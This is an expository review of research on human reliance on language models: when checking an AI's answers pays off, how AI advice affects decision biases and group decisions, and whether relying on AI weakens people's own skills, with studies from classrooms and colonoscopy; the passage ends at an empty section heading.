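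People don't seem to choose their checks this way. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them, and recorded which websites they visited. Whether people checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes toward chatbots, such as trust, and less on the answer itself. Some always checked and others never did, whereas most people following the rule would check some answers and skip others.

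### The case for deferring to a good model

Philosophers have a general argument for deferring to experts, which Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls the track-record argument. The argument is that if a source is reliably better than you at some kind of question, you will be right most often if you adopt its answers outright, because mixing in your own weaker judgment will, on average, make you less accurate.

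Shaw and Nave's Study 3 shows how strong this argument can be. Participants with rewards and feedback, the most discerning in the study, rejected 42.3 percent of the model's wrong answers but also 7.8 percent of its right ones. At those rates, if the model had been right 90 percent of the time, they would have rejected about 42 wrong answers and 70 right ones out of 1,000. Even if they had solved every problem on which they rejected a wrong answer, they would have done better by accepting every answer once the model was right more than about 84 percent of the time. For the control group, the threshold was about 62 percent.

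Lange accepts deferring to an AI by default, but opposes letting its answer entirely replace a person's own reasons. He lists four grounds for not deferring: the question is outside the area where the system has proved reliable, there are signs of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the person has evidence that the system probably did not take into account.

These exceptions matter a lot for general-purpose language models. A narrow medical imaging system can have a long record on one kind of scan, but a person who asks a chatbot about her pension, her rash and her landlord may know nothing about its record on any of them. Lange thinks few current systems meet his conditions, which also include regular reliability checks and ways for users to notice when something is wrong. That standard seems too strict for small decisions, where a reasonable guess about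 accuracy is enough.

### Not knowing where the model fails

A model's average accuracy can be a poor guide to its accuracy on a particular question. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) illustrates this with a bridge whose supports are unevenly spaced, leaving a safe 2-metre span and a dangerous 8-metre one. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80 percent of the walk on the long span, so the average length she experiences is 6.8 metres (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). The supports represent questions the AI can answer reliably. Long gaps between them contain more questions, so users land in those gaps more often than the average gap would lead one to expect.

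This is a good reason to be wary of headline test scores, but not to second-guess individual answers. Someone who can't tell which answers are wrong can't usefully pick which ones to reject. She does best to judge the model by its record on her kind of question and decide from that whether to rely on it for those questions.

Knowing a subject can help a person guess where a language model will fail. In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted the results of scientific experiments. Their stated confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, but they did better on experiments that human experts rated as easier to predict. Those raters were experts, though, and many people consult models about things they don't know. Explanations may not help them much. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that explanations written by a model were associated with poorer detection of its errors.

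Gans argues that making a model larger raises its average reliability without making it more even. The effect is like doubling the number of supports under a bridge so that its spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres. Someone walking across still spends 80 percent of her time on the longer span. But once a model's weakest areas are reliable enough for a user's purposes, she has less need to know where it is strong.

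Ibrahim and colleagues warn that as models improve, their remaining errors become harder to spot because they write more convincingly. Suppose the chance of an error in the contract example falls from 5 to 1 percent, while the chance of catching one falls from 80 to 40 percent. The check is then worth $8 and costs $10, so the woman should stop checking. Without the check, her expected loss from mistakes is $20, the same as when she checked the weaker model, and she saves fifteen minutes. Better models can justify less checking even when their errors are harder to find, provided errors become rare enough and the possible loss doesn't grow.

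### Errors that many people share

If 1,000 people get advice from separate sources that are each right 95 percent of the time, about 50 of them will be wrong on a typical question. If they all ask the same equally accurate model, all 1,000 will be wrong on about one question in twenty and none will be wrong on the rest. Each person is right equally often in both cases, so shared errors give no individual a reason to trust the model less. But they matter to society, because thousands of people might misread the same tax rule or buy the same unsuitable investment.

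Using different models may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found that their errors correlated at .74 to .82. Some of this correlation may be unavoidable. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that any two forecasters will tend to fail on the same hard questions, so whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement to expect anyway.

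A second opinion from another model is less useful when both models make the same errors. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams that had been right switched to a wrong answer more than 10 percent of the time when two AIs agreed on it, compared with 1.7 percent overall. Yazan and colleagues found that people who consulted another AI were more accurate, but people who searched the web were not. However, the researchers had planted the chatbot's errors, so a second AI was not especially likely to repeat them. When a model makes a mistake of its own, a contract, an official website or a person with first-hand knowledge is less likely than another model to share it.

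As models improve, shared errors should become rarer, but more people may rely on the same few models and fewer may check the answers. The checking rule counts only the loss to the person who checks. If she reports an error and the developer corrects it, everyone who would have received the same answer also benefits, so people who follow the rule would check less than is best for society. Testing by developers and independent organisations can make up for some of the missing checks.

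### Decisions that turn on personal values

All these calculations require an answer that is right or wrong. The model can be wrong about the notice period in the woman's contract, but whether she should take the job depends partly on how much she cares about money, free time and living near her sister. Ibrahim and colleagues note that overreliance is harder to detect in such decisions and may matter more, because uncritical agreement can affect a person's identity and autonomy.

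One proposal is to judge reliance by its results. Someone would count as overreliant if she relied on the model and did not achieve what she wanted, perhaps weeks later. This works fairly well when she has a clear goal, such as a shorter commute, but less well when the advice has changed her goal. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, a conversation of up to ten minutes temporarily raised the importance people gave to personal success. If a model persuades someone to care more about salary and she is later pleased with her salary, her satisfaction doesn't show that the advice suited her.

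She therefore has less reason to defer to the model here, but she still has some. She can rely on it for facts, such as what the contract commits her to, and weigh the options herself. A future model that knew her well might also predict better than she can which job she would be happy in, and that would be a serious reason to listen to it. But more accurate predictions would not settle whether she would rather make the choice herself, or whether happiness is what she wants most from a job.

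### Keeping the ability to check

A person who always defers to a model may become less able to notice when she shouldn't. Lange calls this "expertise atrophy" and argues that specialists stay engaged when they treat AI advice as one reason among others. That may be optimistic, because if his four exceptions seldom apply, a specialist who follows his rule will defer nearly all the time and get little practice.

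How much this matters depends on the skill. Ibrahim and colleagues consider it relatively harmless to lose speed at mental arithmetic, since calculators are highly reliable and the skill is narrow. They worry more about critical reasoning and judgment, which people need in many situations, including when they decide whether to believe a model. Whether people lose these abilities by using models is an empirical question, but if they do, the checking rule leaves out that loss. In the contract example, if lack of practice cuts the woman's chance of catching an error from 80 to 40 percent, the value of a check falls from $80 to $40.

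People also learn how reliable a model is by checking its answers. In Biswas's simulation, users learn the true quality of an answer only when they verify it, and otherwise they get a more favorable impression. A real person who never checks has little basis for the error rate she puts into the rule, so it makes sense to check a few answers even when no single check seems worth the trouble, preferably on subjects where she may later have to rely on her own judgment.

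As models improve, checking their answers gives people less practice at finding mistakes. Someone who checks 100 answers from a model that is wrong 1 percent of the time will, on average, come across one error. To maintain this skill, she would probably have to solve some problems before asking the model, or practise on examples chosen because they contain errors.

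## When a model's help makes decisions more analytical

People who take a model's advice without checking it can still make better decisions. Suppose the woman with the job offer hesitates because she has just spent $3,000 on a course that is useful only in her present job. She reads in a language model's reply that the money is gone whichever job she takes, and she accepts the offer. Her choice is less biased, but she didn't necessarily reason more analytically. She may have reconsidered the decision without counting the course, or simply taken a sensible recommendation.

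To tell whether a model's help made someone's decision more analytical, researchers can look at what the person considered before choosing. They can also have the person work without the model on a new problem that invites the same error, such as deciding whether to sit through a dull play because the tickets were expensive. Experiments on language models and bias have mostly measured only the choice.

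### Advice on four common biases

In August 2025, the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy that applies behavioural science to policy, ran an experiment with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US, reported in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). More than half of them had never used a language model. BIT randomly assigned participants to one of four groups and gave them short scenarios to work through. The first group had no model. The second could click for advice from Pip, an assistant that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The third saw advice by default, because they had to send Pip a message before they could answer, and the message box already contained a request for help. The fourth also had to send a message, but BIT had instructed Pip to ask open questions and not give answers.

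Each scenario came in two versions, and the researchers measured how much people's answers differed between them.

The sunk cost fallacy is sticking with something because of money or effort already spent that can't be recovered. Participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting when the local library offered them a better room for free. Some had already paid the hotel $300, and others had paid a $30 deposit and still owed $270.

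Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out, even if it was sensible given what was known at the time. Participants imagined driving a passenger to the airport by a route that makes drivers late 11 percent of the time, instead of one that makes them late 15 percent of the time. In one version, the passenger missed the flight. Participants then chose a route for the next trip.

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just seen. Participants were shown either 100 or 50,000, which they knew was a random figure, and said whether the number of babies born in the US each day was above or below it. Then they estimated the number of daily births.

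In the decoy effect, adding a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one more attractive. Participants chose between an online magazine subscription for $59 and a print and online bundle for $125. Half also saw a print-only subscription for $125.

| Bias and how BIT measured it | No model | Advice on request | Advice shown | Questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs: extra share keeping the hotel after paying $300 | 29 points | 23 points | 16 points | 24 points |
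| Outcome bias: extra share choosing the worse route after a missed flight | 32 points | 26 points | 10 points | 25 points |
| Anchoring: rise in the median estimate with the higher number | 24,000 births | 10,000 births | 2,000 births or less | 20,000 births |
| Decoy effect: fall in the share choosing the $59 subscription | 10 points | 18 points | 30 points | 17 points |

Showing people advice nearly halved the effect of sunk costs and cut outcome bias by about two thirds. The other groups with a model did not differ reliably from the group without one on either bias. People who could ask for advice had to press a button to get it, so many may never have seen any.

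In the sunk cost result, some of the gap between the two versions may reflect sensible attention to savings, since people who had paid only the $30 deposit could save $270 by moving to the library. But keeping the hotel was a mistake in both versions, because the library was free and better. Advice made this mistake less common among those who had paid $30 (from about 23 to 16 percent) and those who had paid $300 (from about 52 to 32 percent). This is good evidence that advice improved people's choices, although almost a third of the second group still kept the hotel.

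The model's advice reduced anchoring mostly by giving people information. BIT's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025), a companion report, points out that people who saw advice saw the correct answer, about 9,900 births a day. The group that received only questions could have come close by reasoning that if about 340 million Americans live for about 80 years each, there should be roughly 4.25 million births a year, or 11,600 a day. But their answers were nearly as anchored as those of people without a model.

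The advice strengthened the decoy effect. In the group without a model, the print-only option didn't lead more people to choose the bundle, as it had in earlier studies by other researchers. Among people who saw advice, adding the print-only option cut the share choosing the $59 online subscription from about 85 to 55 percent. In BIT's tests, Pip sometimes correctly identified the print-only option as a decoy that pushes people towards the bundle, and then recommended the bundle as the most logical choice. The bundle is obviously better than print alone at the same price, but that doesn't make it worth $66 more than the online version. People could have noticed this by thinking the advice through, so the result suggests that many followed Pip's recommendation without examining its reasons.

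### Whether people reasoned differently

Pip's questions, which prompted people to think, did not reliably reduce any of the four biases. This suggests that the advice did not work by making people think harder. But the questions were very general, such as what a successful outcome would look like, and someone who has never heard of sunk costs may not discover the idea from answering them. Quan and Chin's assistant, which asked about people's own notes, did improve their choices.

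The questions did appear to have an effect in a fifth scenario, about whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five. Without a model, approval was about 71 points higher for switching a train onto another track than for pushing a man off a bridge. That gap was about 14 points smaller among people who received questions. BIT suggests that they noticed what the two cases have in common and judged them more consistently. This is the best sign in the experiment that a model changed how people reasoned, but it doesn't show that they reasoned better, because there may be a moral difference between diverting a train and using a man's body to stop it.

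The experiment also included two new problems that everyone solved without the model, and the groups did not differ significantly on either. Neither problem was a good test of whether people had learned anything. One was about a gym membership with a decoy, and Pip's earlier advice on decoys had been poor. In the other, people said how likely they were to see a film with terrible reviews. Some already had a non-refundable ticket, while others would have to buy one for $20. A rational person might go if it cost nothing more but stay at home if it cost $20. A better test would have compared people who had paid for their ticket with people who had received one free.

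People can learn to avoid such mistakes. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop et al., 2026) describes a course whose effects lasted at least 16 months. The course was built around five rules of reasoning, including one about sunk costs. It is unclear whether a model's explanation could teach a rule like this in a few minutes.

Dropout weakens all of BIT's comparisons. Among people without a model, 94 percent finished the experiment, compared with 70 percent of those who saw advice and 65 percent of those who received questions. The people who stayed may have been more interested in AI, or more patient, since Pip took up to ten seconds to reply. When BIT assumed that those who left would have given the answers most damaging to its findings, some of the effects shrank greatly or reversed. That assumption is extreme, but the true effects could easily be smaller than the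 ones in the table.

### A second decision after talking to ChatGPT

In *GenAI Improves Decision-Making*, Wyszynski, Westermann and colleagues (2025) had 434 people make decisions in scenarios that tend to bring out biases, exchange one message with ChatGPT, and decide again. Some used ChatGPT with its standard instructions, and others used it with instructions meant to make them reflect. With the standard instructions, the biases had less influence on the second decision in every scenario. The reflective instructions did not strengthen the effect, although the researchers had expected them to.

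Because people decided twice, the researchers could see how their choices changed. But everyone used ChatGPT in between, so some of the improvement may have come from considering the question again. The results support the claim that choices became less biased, but they don't show whether people had reasoned more analytically or would do better on a new problem without ChatGPT.

Hidden instructions can also steer people's choices. *Experimenting with GenAI*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports very large effects from changing an assistant's background instructions to counter well-known decision biases. Whether the assistance worked depended on how people engaged with it, which varied widely. This kind of help could be valuable in a pension or insurance service, but customers may choose better without knowing which mistake they avoided, so they would have little to apply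 to other decisions.

### Longer lists and similar forecasts

Researchers can study people's reasoning more directly by asking them to write down what they considered. *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* describes an experiment with 348 people who had held jobs involving business strategy. Participants watched pitches for two real startups, one selling a water-filter bottle and the other a charging and storage device for power sockets. They listed each startup's pros and cons and predicted which would be more successful. The bottle company had done well and the other had failed. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, and some had only three minutes per startup.

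The researchers used the lists to describe each person's mental picture of the problem. Breadth was the number of categories, such as costs or market size, that a list covered, with up to ten for each startup. Depth was the average number of points per category. Similarity was how close a list came to the average of everyone's lists. The table gives the distance from that average, so a higher figure means less similarity.

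| | No model, no time limit | Model, no time limit | No model, three minutes | Model, three minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth (categories) | 4.1 | 9.4 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Depth (points per category) | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Distance from the average list | 1.01 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 1.23 |
| Predicted the successful startup | 62% | 66% | 54% | 65% |

People who used the model made lists that were broader, shallower and less like the average. They also paid more attention to matters other than the customer, such as costs and competitors. When there was no time limit, these matters made up 42 percent of their points, compared with 17 percent for people without the model. This looks like more analytical thinking, and for some people it may have been.

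But the model's instructions contained the same ten categories that the researchers used to measure breadth. Anyone who asked for pros and cons was supposed to get ten of each, labelled by category, so a participant could double the breadth of her list by copying. The drop in similarity also doesn't show that people who used the model thought more independently. A long list is usually far from an average that includes many short ones, so their lists may still have closely resembled one another.

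The predictions did not improve by a statistically significant amount. One likely reason is that the model's advice contained little to help people tell the startups apart. It drew only on the pitch videos and offered ten pros and ten cons for each company, regardless of how promising it was. Participants with the model still had to work out which points mattered, and they felt more overloaded with information than those without it. They also felt the lists were less their own and remembered fewer of the points they had written themselves. Across all participants, broader lists were barely associated with better predictions (a correlation of .07).

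The experiment could also have missed a real improvement, because each person made only one prediction and, with about 85 people per group, the test could reliably detect only a difference of roughly 20 percentage points or more. When the researchers repeated the test with two other startups, people under time pressure did predict significantly better with the model. In the original test, though, the researchers had excluded 37 percent of the people who used the model under time pressure, many more than in the other groups. The model may help people who are in a hurry, but the evidence that it improves choices is weak. The evidence that it improves reasoning is no stronger, since nobody knows how much of the lists people had thought through.

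### Better texts and the reasoning behind them

The same problem arises when researchers judge people's reasoning from longer texts. In the *Beyond Black Boxes* experiment, 976 managers each wrote a strategy for a company that would reduce restaurant food waste. They then revised it alone, with GPT-4o, or with a system of three GPT-4o assistants meant to help them explain why their strategy would work. Two experts rated the drafts without knowing who had received help.

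Ordinary GPT-4o raised the ratings by 0.26 points on a five-point scale, compared with revising alone. The system designed to structure people's reasoning made managers more confident but did not raise the ratings on average. It did raise them by 0.42 points for managers with at least ten years of experience. These managers tended to ask it to evaluate and refine their ideas, while people with doctorates more often gave it the whole task. The doctorate holders raised their estimates of success by 8 points more than those who revised alone, but quality did not reliably improve.

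The ratings support the claim that GPT-4o improved the written strategies, but they don't show which managers understood a suggestion and which just pasted it in. The experienced managers' requests suggest that at least some of them used the structured system to reason. However, this group had only 184 people, and nobody tested them afterwards on another strategy without help.

In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people a set of documents that differed in relevance and trustworthiness, and asked them to write an essay justifying a decision about a civic issue. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a language model throughout, only in the first third of that time, only in the last third, or not at all. The researchers measured both the essays and what participants remembered.

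When participants had 10 minutes, those who had the model from the start wrote better essays than those who began without it. When they had 30 minutes, those who began without the model wrote better essays and remembered more of the documents. The extra 20 minutes greatly improved the essays of people who began without the model, but hardly helped the others. Participants rated their own critical thinking nearly the same in every group, so a questionnaire would not have detected these differences.

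A model can therefore help people produce a better-argued decision when they have too little time to read everything. But the essay scores depended mainly on the arguments, some of which could have come from the model. People with early access and plenty of time had poorer recall, which suggests that they had worked through less of the evidence themselves. They would probably be less prepared to answer a follow-up question without the model.

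### Groups that share more of what they know

The most direct evidence of a better decision process comes from conversations between people. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three discussed three job candidates by text chat and tried to choose the best. Each member knew some facts that everyone had and some that nobody else had. Each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so the group could identify the best one only by pooling what its members knew.

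In some groups, a language model summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members to speak and argued for alternatives when members seemed to agree too quickly. It did not know the candidates' qualities, so it could not supply the answer. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5 percent of the groups with this help and 32.6 percent of those without it. The result was the same whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

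The conversations also changed. When the model wrote to the whole group, members revealed 2.3 of the facts about the best candidate that only one member knew, compared with 1.7 without a model. When it wrote to members privately, they repeated widely known facts about half as often, after accounting for the length and content of the discussion, but did not reveal significantly more of the facts that only one member knew. Copying the model's answer can't explain these changes in how people gathered and used information.

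Some of the gain may still have come from greater agreement, because a group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with the model were much more likely to be unanimous, whether or not they chose the best candidate. The comparison groups had no help, so a written reminder to share private information might have worked as well. A second hiring decision without the model would show whether members had learned to ask one another for missing facts, or shared more only because the model kept prompting them.

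## Whether analytical habits weaken once the model is gone

People who let a language model do some of their thinking may get worse at doing it themselves. The argument for this has three premises:

1. People keep up their analytical reasoning by practising it.
2. A model's help takes the place of some of that practice.
3. Nothing else in their lives makes up for the practice they lose.

If all three premises hold, people's analytical reasoning should weaken as they rely on models more, and the loss should show when they work without one. The first premise sounds plausible because many skills fade with disuse. The third gets less attention, but the argument fails without it. For example, a manager who no longer drafts budgets may spend the time questioning other people's budgets and get as much practice at reasoning as before.

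The weakening could be in skill, persistence or habit. Someone who has lost skill tries as hard as ever but gets more answers wrong. Someone who has lost persistence could still solve the problem but gives up sooner. A change in habit affects whether people start thinking at all. The woman with the job offer might still be able and willing to spend an evening comparing two jobs, but no longer do so unless somebody suggests it.

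Losses of skill, persistence and analytical habit need different tests. To detect lost skill, researchers can pay people for right answers to new problems and see how many they solve. To detect lost persistence, they can measure how long people keep working on a difficult task. The task should be unrelated to anything the model helped with, because people also give up on problems they never learned to solve. A test of analytical habit must not make it obvious that careful thought is needed. The Cognitive Reflection Test would work if people took it unaided some weeks after a period of relying on a model.

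### Ten minutes of help, then none

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems of increasing difficulty. Some had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the others worked alone. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so people could get the result just by typing "answer?". After about ten minutes the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems to solve unaided. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

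The second experiment repeated this with more people and a short test beforehand. The third used reading comprehension. Participants read two short texts that disagreed, for example about whether video game tournaments are a sport, and chose how one writer would respond to the other. They had help with five questions and then answered three without it.

| Unaided problems at the end | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no earlier help | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no earlier help |
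|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment (305 people analysed) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All these differences are statistically significant except the one for skipping in the second experiment.

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI who were bad at fractions could reach three by copying from the assistant. As a result, the analysis left out 26 percent of the people who worked alone and only 3 percent of those with AI. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a test taken beforehand and lost similar shares of both groups. The gap in that experiment, 6 points or a fifth of a standard deviation, is the better estimate for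 fractions.

Skipped problems counted as wrong, which explains part of the gap in the second experiment but not all of it. Even among the problems they attempted, people who had used AI solved about 79 percent, compared with about 83 percent for the others.

Afterwards, the researchers asked the people in the second experiment's AI group how they had used the assistant.

| How people used the AI | Share of the AI group | Solved unaided | Skipped |
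|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| (No AI available) | | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as people who never had the assistant, and nearly all of the harm was among those who asked for answers. But people chose how to use the assistant, so these results may partly reflect differences between the people themselves. In the bottom two rows, people who ignored the assistant scored 12 points higher than people who didn't have one, even though both groups had practised under almost the same conditions. Those who ignored it were probably more able or more determined, in ways that the three easy problems at the start did not detect. People who asked for answers may likewise have been less interested in fractions from the beginning.

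Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people gave up more readily. The first is that a model that finishes problems in seconds changes people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working unaided starts to feel unusually slow and hard. They expect each use of the model to make the next one more attractive. The second is that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of, so they have less reason to expect that they will succeed if they keep trying. Both explanations are still guesses, because the experiments measured neither people's sense of how long a problem should take nor their beliefs about their ability.

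### Missed practice

A simpler explanation is that the two groups had done different amounts of work. By the end of the second experiment, people without AI had worked through 11 fraction problems, while many of those with AI had mostly copied answers. One of the three final problems was identical to one of the 11, which gave an advantage to people who had worked it out themselves a few minutes earlier.

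This explanation fits the second premise, that assistance displaces practice, better than it fits the idea that anyone lost an ability. Most adults learned fractions at school and have since grown rusty, and ten minutes of practice probably brought some of the skill back. On this reading, the people who used AI missed that practice but were no worse at fractions than when they arrived.

Missed practice could also explain the skipping. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of motivation that is independent of ability, because wrong answers carried no penalty. But a problem feels harder to someone who has not practised, and people on fixed pay might reasonably skip hard problems to save time. A third group that spent the ten minutes on something unrelated, such as a film clip, would help settle this. If that group did as badly as the people who had used AI, missed practice would be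 enough to explain the results.

Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, used the same kind of task and got a weaker result. In their experiment with 704 British adults, the assistant gave guidance by default and a full answer only if someone explicitly asked. Participants also knew in advance that they would take a test without it. Those who had practised with this assistant, and with no other intervention, solved 62 percent of the test problems, compared with 65 percent for those who had practised alone, a difference that was not statistically significant.

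With about 140 people in each of these two groups, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of roughly 11 points to a gain of 5, which includes the 6-point loss that Liu and colleagues found. Still, fewer than 40 percent of the people with this assistant ever asked for a full answer. If the harm comes from skipping practice, it should be smaller when fewer people skip it.

As in the earlier experiment, people who asked for more answers did worse afterwards. For each additional 10 percent of practice problems on which someone asked for the full answer, their odds of solving a test problem were 32 percent lower. People who were less confident about fractions, or who had a lower need for cognition, also asked for more answers. The link between asking for answers and doing worse remained when Maier and colleagues controlled for confidence, but they measured confidence with a single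 question, which can't capture everything that makes one person better at fractions than another.

### The jolt of losing a tool

People who lose a helpful tool halfway through a task may be annoyed or need a moment to adjust, which would lower their scores for a few minutes without any change in their reasoning. In their second and third experiments, Liu and colleagues gave the people without AI a sidebar of worked examples or reading tips, then removed it before the final problems. This shows that the change in screen layout did not cause the lower scores. However, losing a page of tips is a much smaller loss than losing an assistant that solves everything.

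A large school trial gives better evidence on this point because it took away two different assistants. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports on nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school. They had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, which covered about 15 percent of the semester's material (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third used GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers and, according to Knowledge at Wharton, gave students hints rather than direct answers. All the students then took an exam without AI.

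Students with GPT Base did 48 percent better than the textbook group during practice and 17 percent worse on the exam. Bastani and colleagues conclude that these students had used the model as a "crutch". The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely removed the harm, although students who used it did not outperform the textbook group on the exam.

Both AI groups lost a helpful tool just before the exam, but only one did clearly worse, so losing the tool can't explain much of the result. The groups differed in how much of the mathematics the students had done themselves, which makes this trial the strongest evidence for the second premise. It also shows that a model can help students without replacing their practice.

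According to later accounts of the trial, students who had used GPT Base did not realise that they had learned less. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, found that people's scores while using AI overestimated how well they later did on their own, whereas people who never asked for AI later did better than their earlier scores predicted. This is one reason such losses are easy to miss, since people who judge their ability by their assisted scores will overestimate it.

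### Effects over months and years

These experiments measured effects within minutes or hours. Some effects of talking to a model fade quickly. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the shift in values had faded by the next dilemma. Liu and colleagues say they don't know how long the effects they found last. Researchers who follow people for longer have mostly been unable to use random assignment.

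*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 secondary school students in one Chinese county for up to 30 months. Students reported when they had started using generative AI, and the researchers compared changes in their results with those of students who never started. Before adoption, the two groups had nearly identical scores and trends. Within six months of adoption, average homework scores rose by 18 percent and the time per assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes. Scores on monthly exams taken without AI fell by 20 percent. For students who had used AI for two years or more, scores were 24 percent lower on the high school entrance exam and 18 percent lower on the college entrance exam.

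The more AI replaced students' own practice, the more they lost. After more than five months of use, 81 percent of AI users finished their homework faster than the fastest students without AI, which suggests they were handing it over to the model. Users who spent as long on homework as other students got similar exam scores. Students who used AI for less than an hour a week lost about 5 percent, and those who used it for five hours or more lost about 30 percent. The largest losses were in social science subjects such as politics and geography, so the effect isn't confined to mathematics.

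The size of the effect is hard to believe, however. A fall of 20 percent was 1.4 standard deviations of students' average scores, yet the time saved on homework was only 5 or 6 percent of their total study time. Strömberg and colleagues reply that homework is an especially effective kind of study and that students who outsource it probably outsource other schoolwork too. They also show that falls this large were very rare among students who didn't use AI. But students chose when to start using AI, and some may have started just as they were losing interest in school. The evidence is weaker for the entrance exams than for the monthly exams, because students take entrance exams only once or twice and the researchers could not check for earlier trends.

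Five months of AI use was associated with exam scores about 25 percent lower in early 2023, but only about 16 percent lower by June 2025. The effect also shrank among students who had all started in October 2022, so changes in which students were adopting AI don't fully explain it. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students or teachers were adapting.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* uses ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, rather than asking students about their AI use. It compares word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require them to manipulate a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27 percent relative to graph problems. It fell by 31 percent among high school students and didn't change detectably among ten- and eleven-year-olds.

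When college students later answered questions under supervision, their odds of getting a word problem right had fallen by 25 percent relative to graph problems. A student who would once have had a 70 percent chance of answering correctly would now have about a 64 percent chance. The estimate is based on only 6,698 answers, and the uncertainty range for the 64 percent figure is 57 to just under 70 percent. In unsupervised tests, where students could use AI, the odds instead rose by 85 percent, so changes in the curriculum or the students are an unlikely explanation for the drop.

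The time students took under supervision did not fall on word problems relative to graph problems. Students whose answers had become less accurate were apparently still working as long as earlier students had, which suggests a gap in skill rather than persistence. However, these placement tests decided which courses students could take, so students had a strong reason to keep going, whereas the people in Liu and colleagues' experiments had no such reason.

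These two studies followed young people who were still acquiring the skills in question, so most of what they found is probably students failing to learn the skills rather than losing them. That is serious for schools, but it is weaker evidence about what happens to a forty-year-old who already knows how to compare two pension plans and now asks a model to do it.

### Doctors who already had the skill

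Some of the best-known evidence on experienced adults comes from colonoscopy, where doctors search the bowel for growths that could become cancerous. The AI in these studies marks suspicious spots on live video. It is not a language model, and spotting a growth is closer to trained perception than to analytical reasoning. The studies are still relevant because the doctors were experts and researchers could check how well they performed without the tool.

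*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) of colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres. The study compared the three months before the centres introduced AI with the three months after. The 19 doctors, all highly experienced, found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards. This is a drop of 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

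This was an observational study without a comparison group, so other changes over those months could have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted through Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the system was introduced. Doctors with this heavier workload may search each patient less thoroughly. The patients examined without AI may also have differed from the earlier ones.

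A Norwegian trial has since not found a lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed 5,013 examinations before they had a similar system, while they used it, and after it was removed. The outcome was the share of examinations in which they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

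| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. Six doctors found growths less often than at the start, and five found them more often. The less experienced doctors had up to two years of additional practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some loss of skill. The experienced doctors got no benefit from the system, so they may never have relied on it much.

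Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in timing that might reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. A doctor who expects the system to catch what she misses may search less carefully even on days when it is switched off, then return to her old routine once it is gone for good. That would be a change in habit rather than a loss of skill. The Polish study is more relevant to people who consult language models, since they rarely give the models up and decide some things with help and others without, often on the same day.

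### When other practice fills the gap

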